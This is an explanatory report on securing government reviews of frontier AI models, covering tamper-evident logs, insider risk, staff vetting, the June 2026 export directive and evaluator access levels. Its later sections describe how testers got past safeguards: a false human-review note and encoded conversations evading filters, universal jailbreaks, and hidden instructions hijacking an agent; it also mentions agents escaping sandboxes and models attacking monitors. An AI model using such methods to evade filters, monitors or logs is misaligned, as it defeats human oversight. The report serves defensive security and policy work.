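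M-26-14 may not apply to any of the computers that hold a model's weights during a review. It exempts national security systems and some systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The exemption covers the NSA's classified networks and probably also a classified system at the Commerce Department, because the legal definition of a national security system includes those that handle classified information. National security systems have their own security rules, which draw on the same NIST catalogue. The memorandum does cover systems that a company runs on an agency's behalf, but a developer that hosts its own model for a voluntary test probably isn't doing that.

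Where the memorandum applies, CISA and the FBI can ask for the logs after a suspected break-in. The memorandum gives no such right to a company whose property was on the system, so a developer that wants to see the logs has to get that right in its agreement.

### The hash chain

An administrator who steals weights will probably want to remove the evidence from the access log. Sending the log to a separate machine helps, but that machine's administrator could also alter it. A tamper-evident log makes alterations visible to anyone who checks, although it doesn't prevent them.

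The method relies on a hash function, the calculation that produces the digital fingerprints used to check weight files. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. The common SHA-256 function produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same output.

In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it:

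h(i) = H(h(i−1) || e(i))

Here e(i) is entry i, h(i) is its fingerprint, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, h(0).

In a toy version small enough to check by hand, H is the remainder after division by 97, the starting value is 00, and each entry is the number of weight files read that day. On the second day, somebody reads the full set twice, once to start the model and once to copy it, so the entry is 420. They later change it to 210 to hide the copying.

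| Day | True entry | Fingerprint | Altered entry | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 00210 ÷ 97 leaves 16 | 210 | 16 |
| 2 | 420 | 16420 ÷ 97 leaves 27 | 210 | 16210 ÷ 97 leaves 11 |
| 3 | 210 | 27210 ÷ 97 leaves 50 | 210 | 11210 ÷ 97 leaves 55 |

The third entry is the same in both versions, but its fingerprint has changed from 50 to 55 because the second day's fingerprint feeds into it. Anyone who wrote down 50 on the third evening can tell that the log is no longer the same. (With only 97 possible outputs, a forger could easily find a false entry that fits. With SHA-256 that is hopeless.)

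The thief can recompute every fingerprint after the altered entry and produce a consistent chain that ends in 55 instead of 50. Cutting off the last few entries also leaves a consistent chain. The chain is therefore useful only if a person outside the thief's reach holds a recent fingerprint, such as the 50, and the number of entries it covers.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain makes it hard for the two sides to check one entry without showing each other the rest. To prove that an early entry belongs to the chain, the agency would have to give the developer every later entry, including evaluators' secret prompts, so that the developer could recompute the chain to its end.

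A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry separately, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. Eight entries produce eight hashes, then four, then two, then the root. Changing any entry changes the root.

Suppose the agency wants to prove to the developer that entry 3 is in this log. It sends the entry and three hashes, and the developer does the following:

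1. Hash entry 3, join the result with the hash of entry 4, and hash the pair. This gives the hash for entries 3 and 4.
2. Join that with the hash for entries 1 and 2, and hash again. This covers entries 1 to 4.
3. Join that with the hash for entries 5 to 8, and hash once more.

If the result equals the root that the developer already holds, entry 3 is genuine. The developer has seen none of the other seven.

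Doubling the number of entries in the log adds only one hash to the proof that a given entry is in it. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, or about 35,000 for each day of a 30-day review, the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A similarly short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Web browsers have relied on public logs of this kind for years to catch fraudulent website certificates.

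If the entries are secret, the agency needs to add a long random number to each one before hashing it. Otherwise, the developer could work out an entry such as "eval-7, item 12, success", which has few plausible variants, by hashing each variant until one matched a hash in a proof.

### Why both sides keep the signed root

The organization that hosts the model usually keeps the log and might be embarrassed by what it records. If the host alone holds the root, it can rewrite the log, compute a new root and present both as the original. So the host should send the latest root and the number of entries to the other party at short intervals, perhaps every hour.

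Each side signs the root with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The government's signature lets the developer prove later which root it received, so the government can't disown it. The developer's signature proves that the developer received that root on that day, so it can't present a different one as the original in a dispute. If the host keeps one version of the log for the developer and another for an inspector, they will discover this as soon as they compare roots.

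This works in either direction. When the developer hosts the model, it keeps the log and the government holds the roots.

Sending a root out of a classified facility requires permission, but the roots contain little data. Hourly roots over 30 days total 720 × 32 bytes, or about 23 kilobytes, compared with a terabyte of weights. A person could print each root as 64 letters and digits and carry the sheet out after a security officer had checked it.

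The host can still change up to an hour of recent entries before it sends the next root. The tree also can't show that the log was accurate when it was written, so an administrator who controls the logging software can leave out a theft from the start. To make that harder, the logging software can run on a separate device or inside an enclave, where attestation lets both sides check that it's the version they agreed on.

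The model under test also must have no access to the logging software, so that its actions can create log entries but it can never edit them.

### Who may read the evaluators' prompts

The agency may consider its prompts classified, but the developer wants to know whether somebody is distilling its model or using it in a real attack.

This dispute is mainly about the query log. The other two logs contain no prompts, and they are the ones that would show a theft of the weights. An agency with custody could send both to the developer every day, with code numbers in place of the names of intelligence staff. Doing so would reveal few legitimate secrets, so a refusal would be hard to justify.

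The two sides could agree to limit the query log to metadata. The developer would then see which account was active, when, how many words went in and out, and how many tools the model used, but not the content. It could notice an account still running after the test has ended, or one producing ten times as much text as the test plan calls for, but it couldn't tell a simulated attack from a real one that uses the same number of tools. NIST also warns that patterns and times of use in a log can reveal information about individuals, and an intelligence agency's patterns could also reveal its priorities. For example, a developer that sees 30,000 prompts under one item of the test plan and 200 under another might infer that the first matters more to the agency.

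Another option is to seal the content. The system encrypts each prompt and reply as it logs them, and the agency and the developer each hold a share of the key. Their agreement lists the events that permit opening the logs, such as the model's weights turning up somewhere else or an agent reaching a system outside the sandbox. After such an event, they combine their shares in a secure room and read the relevant entries. The Merkle proof confirms that the text has not changed since it was logged. However, the agency could refuse to contribute its share, and the developer's only recourse would be the contract. Sealing also doesn't help detect misuse that looks ordinary from outside, because nobody would have a reason to open the entries.

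Or a reviewer with a security clearance, trusted by both sides, could read the content and tell the developer only whether the use matched the test plan. NIST's catalogue already allows an outside organization with the right authority to review logs that an agency can't review itself. Finding such a person may be difficult. Getting a clearance can take longer than the review, an employee of the developer would return to the company knowing government secrets, and an official might be reluctant to accuse colleagues. There is also too much to read. At ten seconds each, the 35,000 entries from one day of testing would take 97 hours.

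So software would have to choose what the reviewer reads, and much of that software is now AI. Under CISA's guidance, the output of AI tools is derived data, not an authoritative record, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). Model tests add a further problem because the model under test has written a large part of the query log. Under the October practices, operators should treat that model's outputs as possible attacks on the monitors and have a model from a different family cross-check important facts.

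The best arrangement probably combines these. The developer would get the full weight and administrative logs, but only metadata from the query log. The query content would stay sealed, except that the reviewer would have the right to open a random sample each week. Sampling would give evaluators a reason to stick to the test plan that sealing alone doesn't, because they would know the reviewer might read any prompt.

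If the developer hosts the model and can read the prompts, the government needs a record of everyone at the developer who opens a stored prompt. It also needs regular root hashes of that record so that it can detect any later edits.

The query log is dangerous to keep. When evaluators ask a reduced-safeguard version of the model for attack code, the log records any code it produces. M-26-14 requires an agency to keep its logs for at least a year, so these replies could remain in storage for 11 months after the agency has erased the weights. They need the same protection as the model's most sensitive output, and backups need much the same protection.

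### How often logs catch an intruder

The State Department discovered an espionage campaign through its logs in June 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of government and industry experts who investigated serious incidents, linked the hackers to China in its 2024 report. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the tokens that give users access to their mailboxes. They got into mailboxes at 22 organizations, including that of the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes the US testing center.

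The State Department was the first victim to notice the intrusion. On June 15 its security staff saw anomalies in access to its mail, and the next day a rule they had written raised several alerts. The rule analyzed a log of each time somebody opened an item in a mailbox. State had this log because it paid Microsoft for a more expensive license than many other customers had. Microsoft later extended the log to cheaper licenses.

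The case is good evidence for keeping detailed logs and having someone decide in advance what would look wrong, but weaker evidence that logs protect anything. The Board found that the hackers had been in some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and they took about 60,000 emails from State alone. Stealing the signing key was more like stealing weights than reading the mail was, but Microsoft said that because of its retention policies it had no logs showing the key's theft. The Board reported that the company still didn't know how or when the key was stolen.

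Unauthorized access is easier to detect at a model facility than in a mail system. People open mail all day from several devices, but only one program should ever read the weight files, so an alert on any other reader would cause few false alarms.

Figures on how long intruders go unnoticed come mostly from companies that investigate break-ins. *M-Trends 2025*, a report by Google's Mandiant, gives a median of 11 days for the cases the company handled in 2024. The median was 10 days when victims discovered the intruder themselves and 26 when an outsider told them. Spies can go unnoticed for much longer. In September 2025 Google described a campaign by suspected Chinese hackers against American technology companies and law firms, among others, in which the intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average. That is four weeks longer than the new federal minimum for keeping logs. An agency that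 kept only the minimum would have lost the entries from the first day of such an intrusion, which the old rule would have preserved.

These figures cover only detected intrusions, in very different kinds of organizations, but they can be compared with the time it takes to copy a model. Over a fast connection with no cap on outbound traffic, copying takes hours, so checking the log once a week would only reveal when the model was taken. A cap gives staff time to spot the intrusion in the log and cut the connection. If the cap stretches a full copy to 30 days, an intruder found after 11 days could have taken 37 percent of the file, and one found after 26 days could have taken 87 percent.

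Whether security staff read the log varies a great deal. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two critical infrastructure organizations that had asked CISA to attack them as a test. At one, CISA's team took over several workstations, gained wider privileges and moved on to other systems, and the security staff never flagged it. At the other, the staff caught and isolated the first attempt. CISA then had to restart the test on the assumption that an attacker was already inside, and the staff still intercepted part of what followed. Two organizations that volunteered can't show how common either result is. CISA's lessons emphasized processes and communication, which logging software doesn't provide.

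According to CISA's logging guidance, a fully connected log source can still be useless in an emergency if its data arrives late, lacks important details, has unreliable times or exists only as a summary. An agency could check for these problems before the developer sends anything by loading a harmless dummy file in place of the weights, having a colleague copy it without warning the people who watch the logs, and timing how long they take to call.

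Even a closely watched log covers only the machines connected to it. It won't show a phone photographing a screen, an evaluator repeating an answer to a friend, or a thief reading the memory chips directly. When an agent escapes, the agency's record of it may end at the last gateway the agency controls. The executive in TechRadar advises companies to rely on the logs of the systems an agent acts on, and to treat the agent's account as a claim, not as evidence. If the agent has reached an outside company, those logs belong to that company, which may not know there is anything to look for.

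## Which staff may use the model

A log can help catch a person who misuses the model, but only after the agency or the developer has given that person an account. Both have to decide who gets one. The agency has to choose among officials who have never used the model, while the developer has to choose among the engineers who built it, some of whom have had access to the weights for months.

### Clearance, need to know and least privilege

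A security clearance is a government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. In the United States, applicants fill in a form, the SF-86, about their foreign contacts, debts, drug use and past addresses, and investigators check the answers. To see particular information at that level, the holder must also need it for their current duties, a requirement known as "need to know".

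An agency can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If it only uses the model through a developer's interface, it probably can't classify the model. It can still require everyone on the test to have a clearance, and it would have to if the test questions were classified.

The least-privilege rule that the October guidance recommends for AI agents suits staff accounts too. If the government runs its own copy, the roles might look like this:

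| Role | What the job requires | What the account should not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Sending prompts, reading replies, running agents in the sandbox | Reading weight files, changing permissions |
| Operator | Starting and stopping the model | Reading prompts, releasing the decryption key |
| Key custodian | Approving the release of the key | Logging in to the server with the encrypted weights |
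| Log reviewer | Reading the logs | Editing the logs, using the model |
| Senior official | Reading the findings | Any use of the model |

The last row probably matters most in Washington. Officials from several parts of the administration will reportedly take part in the reviews, and most of them need a report but don't need an account to use the model.

Permission should also expire. If 40 evaluators each have a working account for a 30-day review, an attacker has 1,200 account-days in which to steal and use a password. If each account works only on the five days when its owner is due to test, the total falls to 200.

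### What insiders have taken

Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance and worked for contractors at the NSA, partly as a systems administrator. In that role he could move files between systems and copy them to removable drives without anyone else's approval. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of secret files. The House intelligence committee later said he had removed about 1.5 million documents, a figure his defenders dispute.

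Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, took secret material home for about two decades before his arrest in 2016. Investigators seized piles of paper and around 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified. At one byte per parameter, that much storage could hold 47 copies of Mistral Large 4. There is no public proof that he passed anything on. For years, neither the checks on what he carried out of the building nor any review of whether he still needed the material stopped him.

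Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computer networks at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. In 2022 and 2023 he posted classified intelligence, including photographs of printed pages, to a chat group on Discord. His clearance gave him access to the network where the intelligence was stored, but his job didn't require him to read it. The Air Force's inspector general found that supervisors had caught him looking at the intelligence more than once and had not fully reported it. Staff on the night shift could also spend hours alone.

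In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. Ding took more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in large clusters. According to prosecutors, he pasted the contents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google's monitoring didn't stop him. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office door, so the entry records showed Ding at work in the United States.

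The four cases show that a clearance is weak protection by itself, since all three government insiders had one. Snowden and Teixeira also did technical support, which suggests vetting the operator who starts the server for a model test at least as carefully as the evaluator who asks the model about nerve agents. None of the four took model weights, and these are famous cases, so they can't show how common such thefts are.

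### How the risk grows with the number of people

The figures in this illustration are invented, because nobody has a good estimate of the real ones. Suppose that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the model during the review, can do it alone, and decides independently of everyone else. The chance that one person doesn't leak it is 0.999. The chance that none of n people does is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times, so:

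chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The risk is 9.5 percent (1 − 0.905) with 100 people and 1 percent with 10. Removing access for 90 people who don't urgently need it therefore cuts the risk by almost nine tenths, which would be difficult to achieve by vetting alone.

Some staff carry more risk than others, and their risks are correlated. An office that has just lost its director and half its budget may have many unhappy employees at once. A foreign intelligence service also chooses its targets deliberately, so a longer list of authorized staff gives it a better chance of finding someone in debt.

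### The two-person rule

Under a two-person rule, two authorized people must approve or carry out a sensitive action together. With the same invented figures, a leak now requires at least two willing people:

| People with access | Each can leak alone | Two must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.0045% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

The last column is calculated as if any two willing people would find each other and work the same shift, which makes the rule look worse than it is. It is also calculated as if people become willing independently, which has the opposite effect. A spy who has recruited one employee can ask that employee to suggest a second, and two friends may talk each other into it.

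To make collusion harder, NIST's catalogue of security controls suggests rotating approval duties among staff. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the SL5 Task Force's first draft of its standard, would also require at least one member of the most heavily vetted group to take part in any operation on the weights. It calls for two authorized people to be present at all times in rooms where anyone can reach the protected network. The draft would enforce the approvals technically, for instance by splitting a key between the two people so that neither can skip the step.

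An administrator who can reset the passwords of both approvers' accounts can approve a request twice, which defeats the two-approval requirement. Under the invented figures, 10 users who must cooperate in pairs contribute a risk of 0.0045 percent, while the administrator, acting alone, contributes 0.1 percent, or about 22 times as much. The two approvers need separate administrators, or hardware tokens that no administrator can copy.

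The two-person rule also fails if approvers stop taking it seriously, and one who gets 50 requests a day will start approving them without checking. It makes sense to reserve the rule for a few actions, such as copying weights, releasing a key, changing permissions and taking files out of the room, because nobody could apply it to tens of thousands of prompts a day. Anyone should be able to stop the model alone, because an agent that has broken out of its sandbox could do damage while staff wait for a second approval.

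After Snowden's leak, Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, announced a two-person rule for systems administrators and a plan to cut their number by about 90 percent, mainly through automation. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not fully carried out its new safeguards. It had not effectively reduced the number of people with special privileges or applied two-person control consistently in its data centers. This precedent is worrying because the NSA had more reason than almost any other organization to get these safeguards right. The agency also decides which models go through the new review.

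### Former and future employers

Few people know how to test a frontier model well, and many who do have worked for companies that build such models. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to take part in a matter that affects their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. Ethics rules also normally bar them from matters involving a former employer for a year after they leave if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless the agency allows them to take part.

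An evaluator who has just left Anthropic would normally stay out of tests of Anthropic's models. Assigning that person to test OpenAI's or Google's models instead would give a rival's recent employee access to those companies' secrets. The developer of the model being tested should at least be able to see the list of evaluators and object to anyone on it.

In April 2026, CAISI lost its new director, Collin Burns, within days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. Tom's Hardware reported that he was pushed out after four days, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gave a slightly different account, in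 which Burns was still going through the hiring process when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall.

Burns resolved the financial conflict by giving up his equity, and a rule keeping him out of Anthropic's tests could have addressed much of the remaining concern. Neither step could have satisfied officials who distrusted the company itself. No one has publicly suggested that he mishandled anything. The episode may discourage other researchers from selling their shares and moving to Washington, which would leave the agency with fewer people who can tell when a developer's explanation doesn't make sense.

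The rules on later employment are looser. A former official can never represent a company before the government on a specific matter the official personally worked on. But an evaluator can test one developer's model in May and work for a competitor in July, as long as they keep the first developer's secrets. An agency could ask for a waiting period of six months or a year, but it would then have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more and don't ask for a waiting period.

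The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders officials to start setting up a "strategic reserve" of AI specialists from outside government to call on when needed. Many would presumably have jobs at AI companies, or want one. The memorandum sets no conflict-of-interest terms for them. The criminal statutes on such conflicts apply only partly to temporary staff and mostly do not apply to contractors, so an agency would have to write the terms into its agreements with them.

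### If the limit applies to the developer's staff

The limit on employees that Axios reported may cover only officials. Blaze Media (2026) understood it to cover the developer's staff. If that is right, it could mean either that no employee may use the model until the review is over or that only named employees may.

A ban can't cover all staff if the developer hosts the test, because its operators have to keep the servers running. If the government hosts a copy, the developer could in principle lock its original away for 30 days, which would reduce the number of people who could leak something. In the invented illustration, the chance of a leak is 63 percent when 1,000 employees could each leak the model alone, and 4.9 percent when only 50 could.

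Limiting staff use of the model improves security less for two reasons. First, most employees can only send prompts, so they could leak the model's answers but not its weights, and the developer can remove the other employees' access to the weights without stopping anyone from using the model. Second, the limit starts late. If staff have already had the model for 90 days, a 30-day ban removes a quarter of their total exposure, and an employee who wanted to steal it has already had three months to do so.

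The effect of taking a model away from staff depends on how much the company uses its own models. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had produced more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May. In September the company said Claude was leading 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These are the companies' own measurements, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. They still suggest that losing access to a model would disrupt a large part of the staff's work.

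A ban on one new model wouldn't stop that work, since employees could go back to the previous one. For a month, the company would lose only what the new model does better. A rule that covers only employees might not achieve even that. If software agents do much of the work under their own accounts, they could keep using the new model while every engineer is locked out. An effective limit would have to cover those accounts too.

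The harm to safety seems harder to accept. Developers keep testing a model for dangerous behavior until shortly before release, and a complete ban would interrupt those tests for 30 days. It would also shut out the people who can fix whatever the government finds. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards before its June launch by moving staff from other teams. If a list of names had been frozen at the start of a review, many of those people might not have been on it.

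The same post commits the company to having technical staff work alongside government evaluators during tests. That commitment fits well with a named list of staff but conflicts with a complete ban, though the company made it before the framework was finished.

A named list is the more sensible rule and probably the more likely one. It could include the server operators, the safeguards engineers, the people running the developer's own safety tests and a few contacts for the evaluators. The developer would need a way to add a specialist within hours, with two approvals and an expiry date for the access. Otherwise, evaluators who discover a fault on day 20 could wait a week for the one engineer who understands it.

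### The export-control directive of June 2026

The US government has already forced a developer to cut off some of its own staff based on their nationality. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for cyber defense.

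At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive covered the company's own foreign employees. Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the directive in a letter that required a license for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models and threatened penalties for noncompliance.

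The directive could reach employees in California because US export regulations have long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule doesn't normally treat permanent residents as foreign persons, although Anthropic's statement used the broader term "foreign national".

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all users. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes how Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. The company hasn't said publicly how many did or what other staff could still do. Some of them must have kept using Fable 5, because during the suspension Anthropic trained a new filter and reported that it blocked the technique behind the dispute in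 over 99 percent of cases.

That technique came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. An official told Axios that the administration considered the matter serious enough to keep the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. However serious the problem was, the worry was that outsiders could get around the safeguards. Nobody publicly accused a foreign employee of anything, and removing foreign employees' access did not repair the filter and may have slowed the repair.

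The government relaxed the controls in stages. On June 26 it allowed the release of Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In a June 30 letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026), Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a license, and he expressly included deemed exports. The foreign employees could therefore use the models again, 18 days after the order.

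The directive wasn't part of the review framework, but it matters for the reported limit on employees. According to Just Security, The Information reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US developers from frontier models, and that companies' objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. If the framework does require a list of named employees, the government might press for it to include only Americans. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the government can also require what companies offer voluntarily, and a developer that agrees to a vague limit can't count on the government interpreting it generously.

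A nationality rule could exclude many leading AI researchers. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Many of them are now citizens or permanent residents, so the rule would exclude a smaller share, but no company publishes that figure.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of users, and to examine how far they have built models into their other tools. An engineer without an account on the new model may still reach it through a coding assistant that calls it in the background. If a developer knows before the review which people and tools can reach the model, it can cut off some of them without turning the model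 off for everyone.

### Vetting by what a person can do

Just Security would replace nationality bans with the technology control plans that defense contractors and chipmakers have used for decades. Such a plan sets out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. For an AI company, the checks would grow with the harm a person could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
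- People who query unreleased models, or run chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber tests, would face questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries.
- The few who can move raw weights or turn off safeguards would get the most searching review, with continuous checks afterwards.

Some roles would still require a license. A weapons test can show the evaluator controlled information even if the model itself isn't controlled, and the government's policy is to refuse Chinese nationals access to military technical data. Just Security expects that companies would have to exclude some employees from such tests, but not from using the model in general.

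The SL5 draft has a similar scheme with five levels. At the third, employees would report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they would also give notice of travel, and at the fifth they would accept restrictions on later employment. Companies would rescreen employees every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the restrictions on later employment would need careful drafting.

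Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting has inherent limits, and leave open whether it can ever be good enough against the most capable states. A company can't search intelligence files. California law gives job candidates the right to request a copy of some background reports. One witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this right can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment.

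NSPM-11 lets agencies offer willing companies help with personnel vetting. Just Security suggests that the agency keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation on access. An engineer who gets a bad recommendation might then lose a job without learning why. The agency would also accumulate files on the people who can reach each company's weights, and hackers could steal them. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, including forms listing applicants' debts and foreign contacts.

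## How much access a useful test needs and what it exposes

After choosing its evaluators, the agency has to agree with the developer on what the evaluators' accounts can do. An evaluator who can only send prompts cannot copy the weights, but may miss a fault that someone who can inspect the model's internals would catch. Deeper access exposes more of the developer's secrets, but it rarely requires the government to hold the weights. The two sides can therefore mostly decide how much access to give separately from who holds the weights.

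### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of access, using terms from software testing. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and sees only the replies. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's inner workings. White-box access is unrestricted, so the evaluator can read the weights, follow every calculation and change the model.

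Several kinds of access lie between the two ends. The developer can let evaluators see the probability the model computes for every possible next token (a fragment of text), and the raw reasoning that many models write before they answer. It can also let them fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, or see its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

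| What the evaluator can do | Usual label | What it reveals about the developer's secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read replies | Black-box | What the model can do and what it refuses; enough replies could help train an imitation |
| See token probabilities | Grey-box | Better material for an imitation; sometimes part of the model itself |
| Read the raw reasoning | Grey-box | How the model works through problems, which a rival could use as training data |
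| Fine-tune on the developer's servers | Grey- or white-box | How easily the safeguards come off |
| Read internal activations | Grey- or white-box | Clues to the architecture; in some combinations, possibly the weights |
| Hold the weights | White-box | The whole model |

Researchers disagree about how to classify the middle rows. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as white-box access, while Hurel and colleagues treat it as grey-box, their middle level. An agreement that promises "grey-box access" therefore doesn't make clear which functions the evaluator will get, and listing them one by one would be safer.

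Casper and colleagues add two categories. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model, such as source code, training data and the developer's test results. De facto white-box access lets evaluators run any analysis they like on the model through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 worked somewhat like this, since customers could retrain the model without receiving it.

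In their comparison of techniques, every test that an evaluator could run with full white-box access is also possible with de facto white-box access. Full access adds only the ability to copy the weights.

### The argument that prompts aren't enough

Casper and colleagues made the first full case for deeper access. Their starting point is that prompts can prove a fault exists but can't prove that one doesn't. Suppose that evaluators send 3,000 prompts, chosen at random from what ordinary users write, and every reply is harmless. They can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.1 percent, because a model that failed more often would probably have failed at least once:

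(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A service that handles 10 million prompts a day could still produce 10,000 bad replies a day at that rate. The calculation also doesn't cover attackers, who choose their prompts with care.

Testers with access to the weights can search more efficiently for inputs that produce a particular bad output. They can calculate a gradient, which shows how much a small change to each number in the input would raise the chance of that output. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a tester without the weights would need about 150,000 queries, changing one number at a time, to estimate what the gradient gives in one calculation. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't be changed by small amounts, but researchers have found workarounds. Some of the resulting prompts look like gibberish, and a person would be very unlikely to think of them.

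An evaluator who can read activations, the model's internal numbers, can also check whether they contain information about the user. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. With prompts alone, an evaluator can compare the model's replies to users who call themselves conservative or liberal, but only in a limited number of conversations. With access to activations, the evaluator can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from them. If the program can't, that is stronger evidence than prompting alone can provide that the model won't pander to either group.

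Evaluators can fine-tune a model to test whether a dangerous ability is gone or only hidden. Researchers have undone much of the safety training of large language models by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. A thief with the weights could do the same, so evaluators learn little about the danger of a theft if they only check whether the model refuses harmful requests.

Documentation mainly saves evaluators time. If they know which tests the developer has already run, they can run different ones, and the developer's code can save them weeks of working out the right fine-tuning settings.

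The paper by Casper and colleagues surveys techniques. It doesn't report an experiment comparing two teams with different access to the same model, and much of its evidence comes from image models or smaller language models. It also acknowledges that some of the best attacks on language models come from people writing clever prompts. Researchers found others by attacking an openly available model with full access, and the same prompts also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. An evaluator without access to a closed model's weights can use that method too.

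### What the US and British testers found in 2025

Two government bodies have since worked with more than an ordinary account. In May 2025 UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company provided:

- prototypes of safeguards that it hadn't released;
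- "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have certain guardrails removed;
- its internal policy on biological misuse;
- the reasoning of the monitor models that check conversations for danger;
- accounts on which it had turned off some protections, including the automatic ban for suspicious users.

The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again, with meetings about once a week. They submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned settings that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Others described universal jailbreaks, which bypass the safeguards for many different requests. By the end, finding a new universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

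Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI a similar range of material for tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that watch for jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several of the weaknesses the testers found. Adding a false note that a human had reviewed the content could get it past an early filter. Another attack encoded a harmful conversation, and Anthropic rebuilt the structure of its safeguards in response because blocking that one attack would have left similar ones open.

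The testers could see the score the filter gave to each attempt, and it is easy to see why this helped. If a filter blocks everything above 0.50, an outsider whose attempt scores 0.97 and whose next attempt scores 0.61 sees two identical refusals. A tester who sees the numbers knows that the second attempt was much closer. (These figures are invented.)

Both companies concluded that deeper access made the testing more effective, and UK AISI agreed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. There is good evidence that the testers found real faults, since the companies admitted to flaws in their own products and fixed them. The evidence for how much the extra access contributed is weaker, because neither company reported a comparison with a team that had only an ordinary account, and both had reason to present the collaboration as a success. OpenAI does say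 that some of the failures would have been much harder for outsiders to find. Such failures can still matter, because a determined attacker may have a year to look for them, while the testers had a few months.

CAISI's best-known result from the same summer depended less on deep access. Its staff had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped them understand the architecture, but they attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. They found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. By combining them with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent, they built an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The episode supports hiring people who know both conventional hacking and AI more than it supports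 giving evaluators deeper access to the model.

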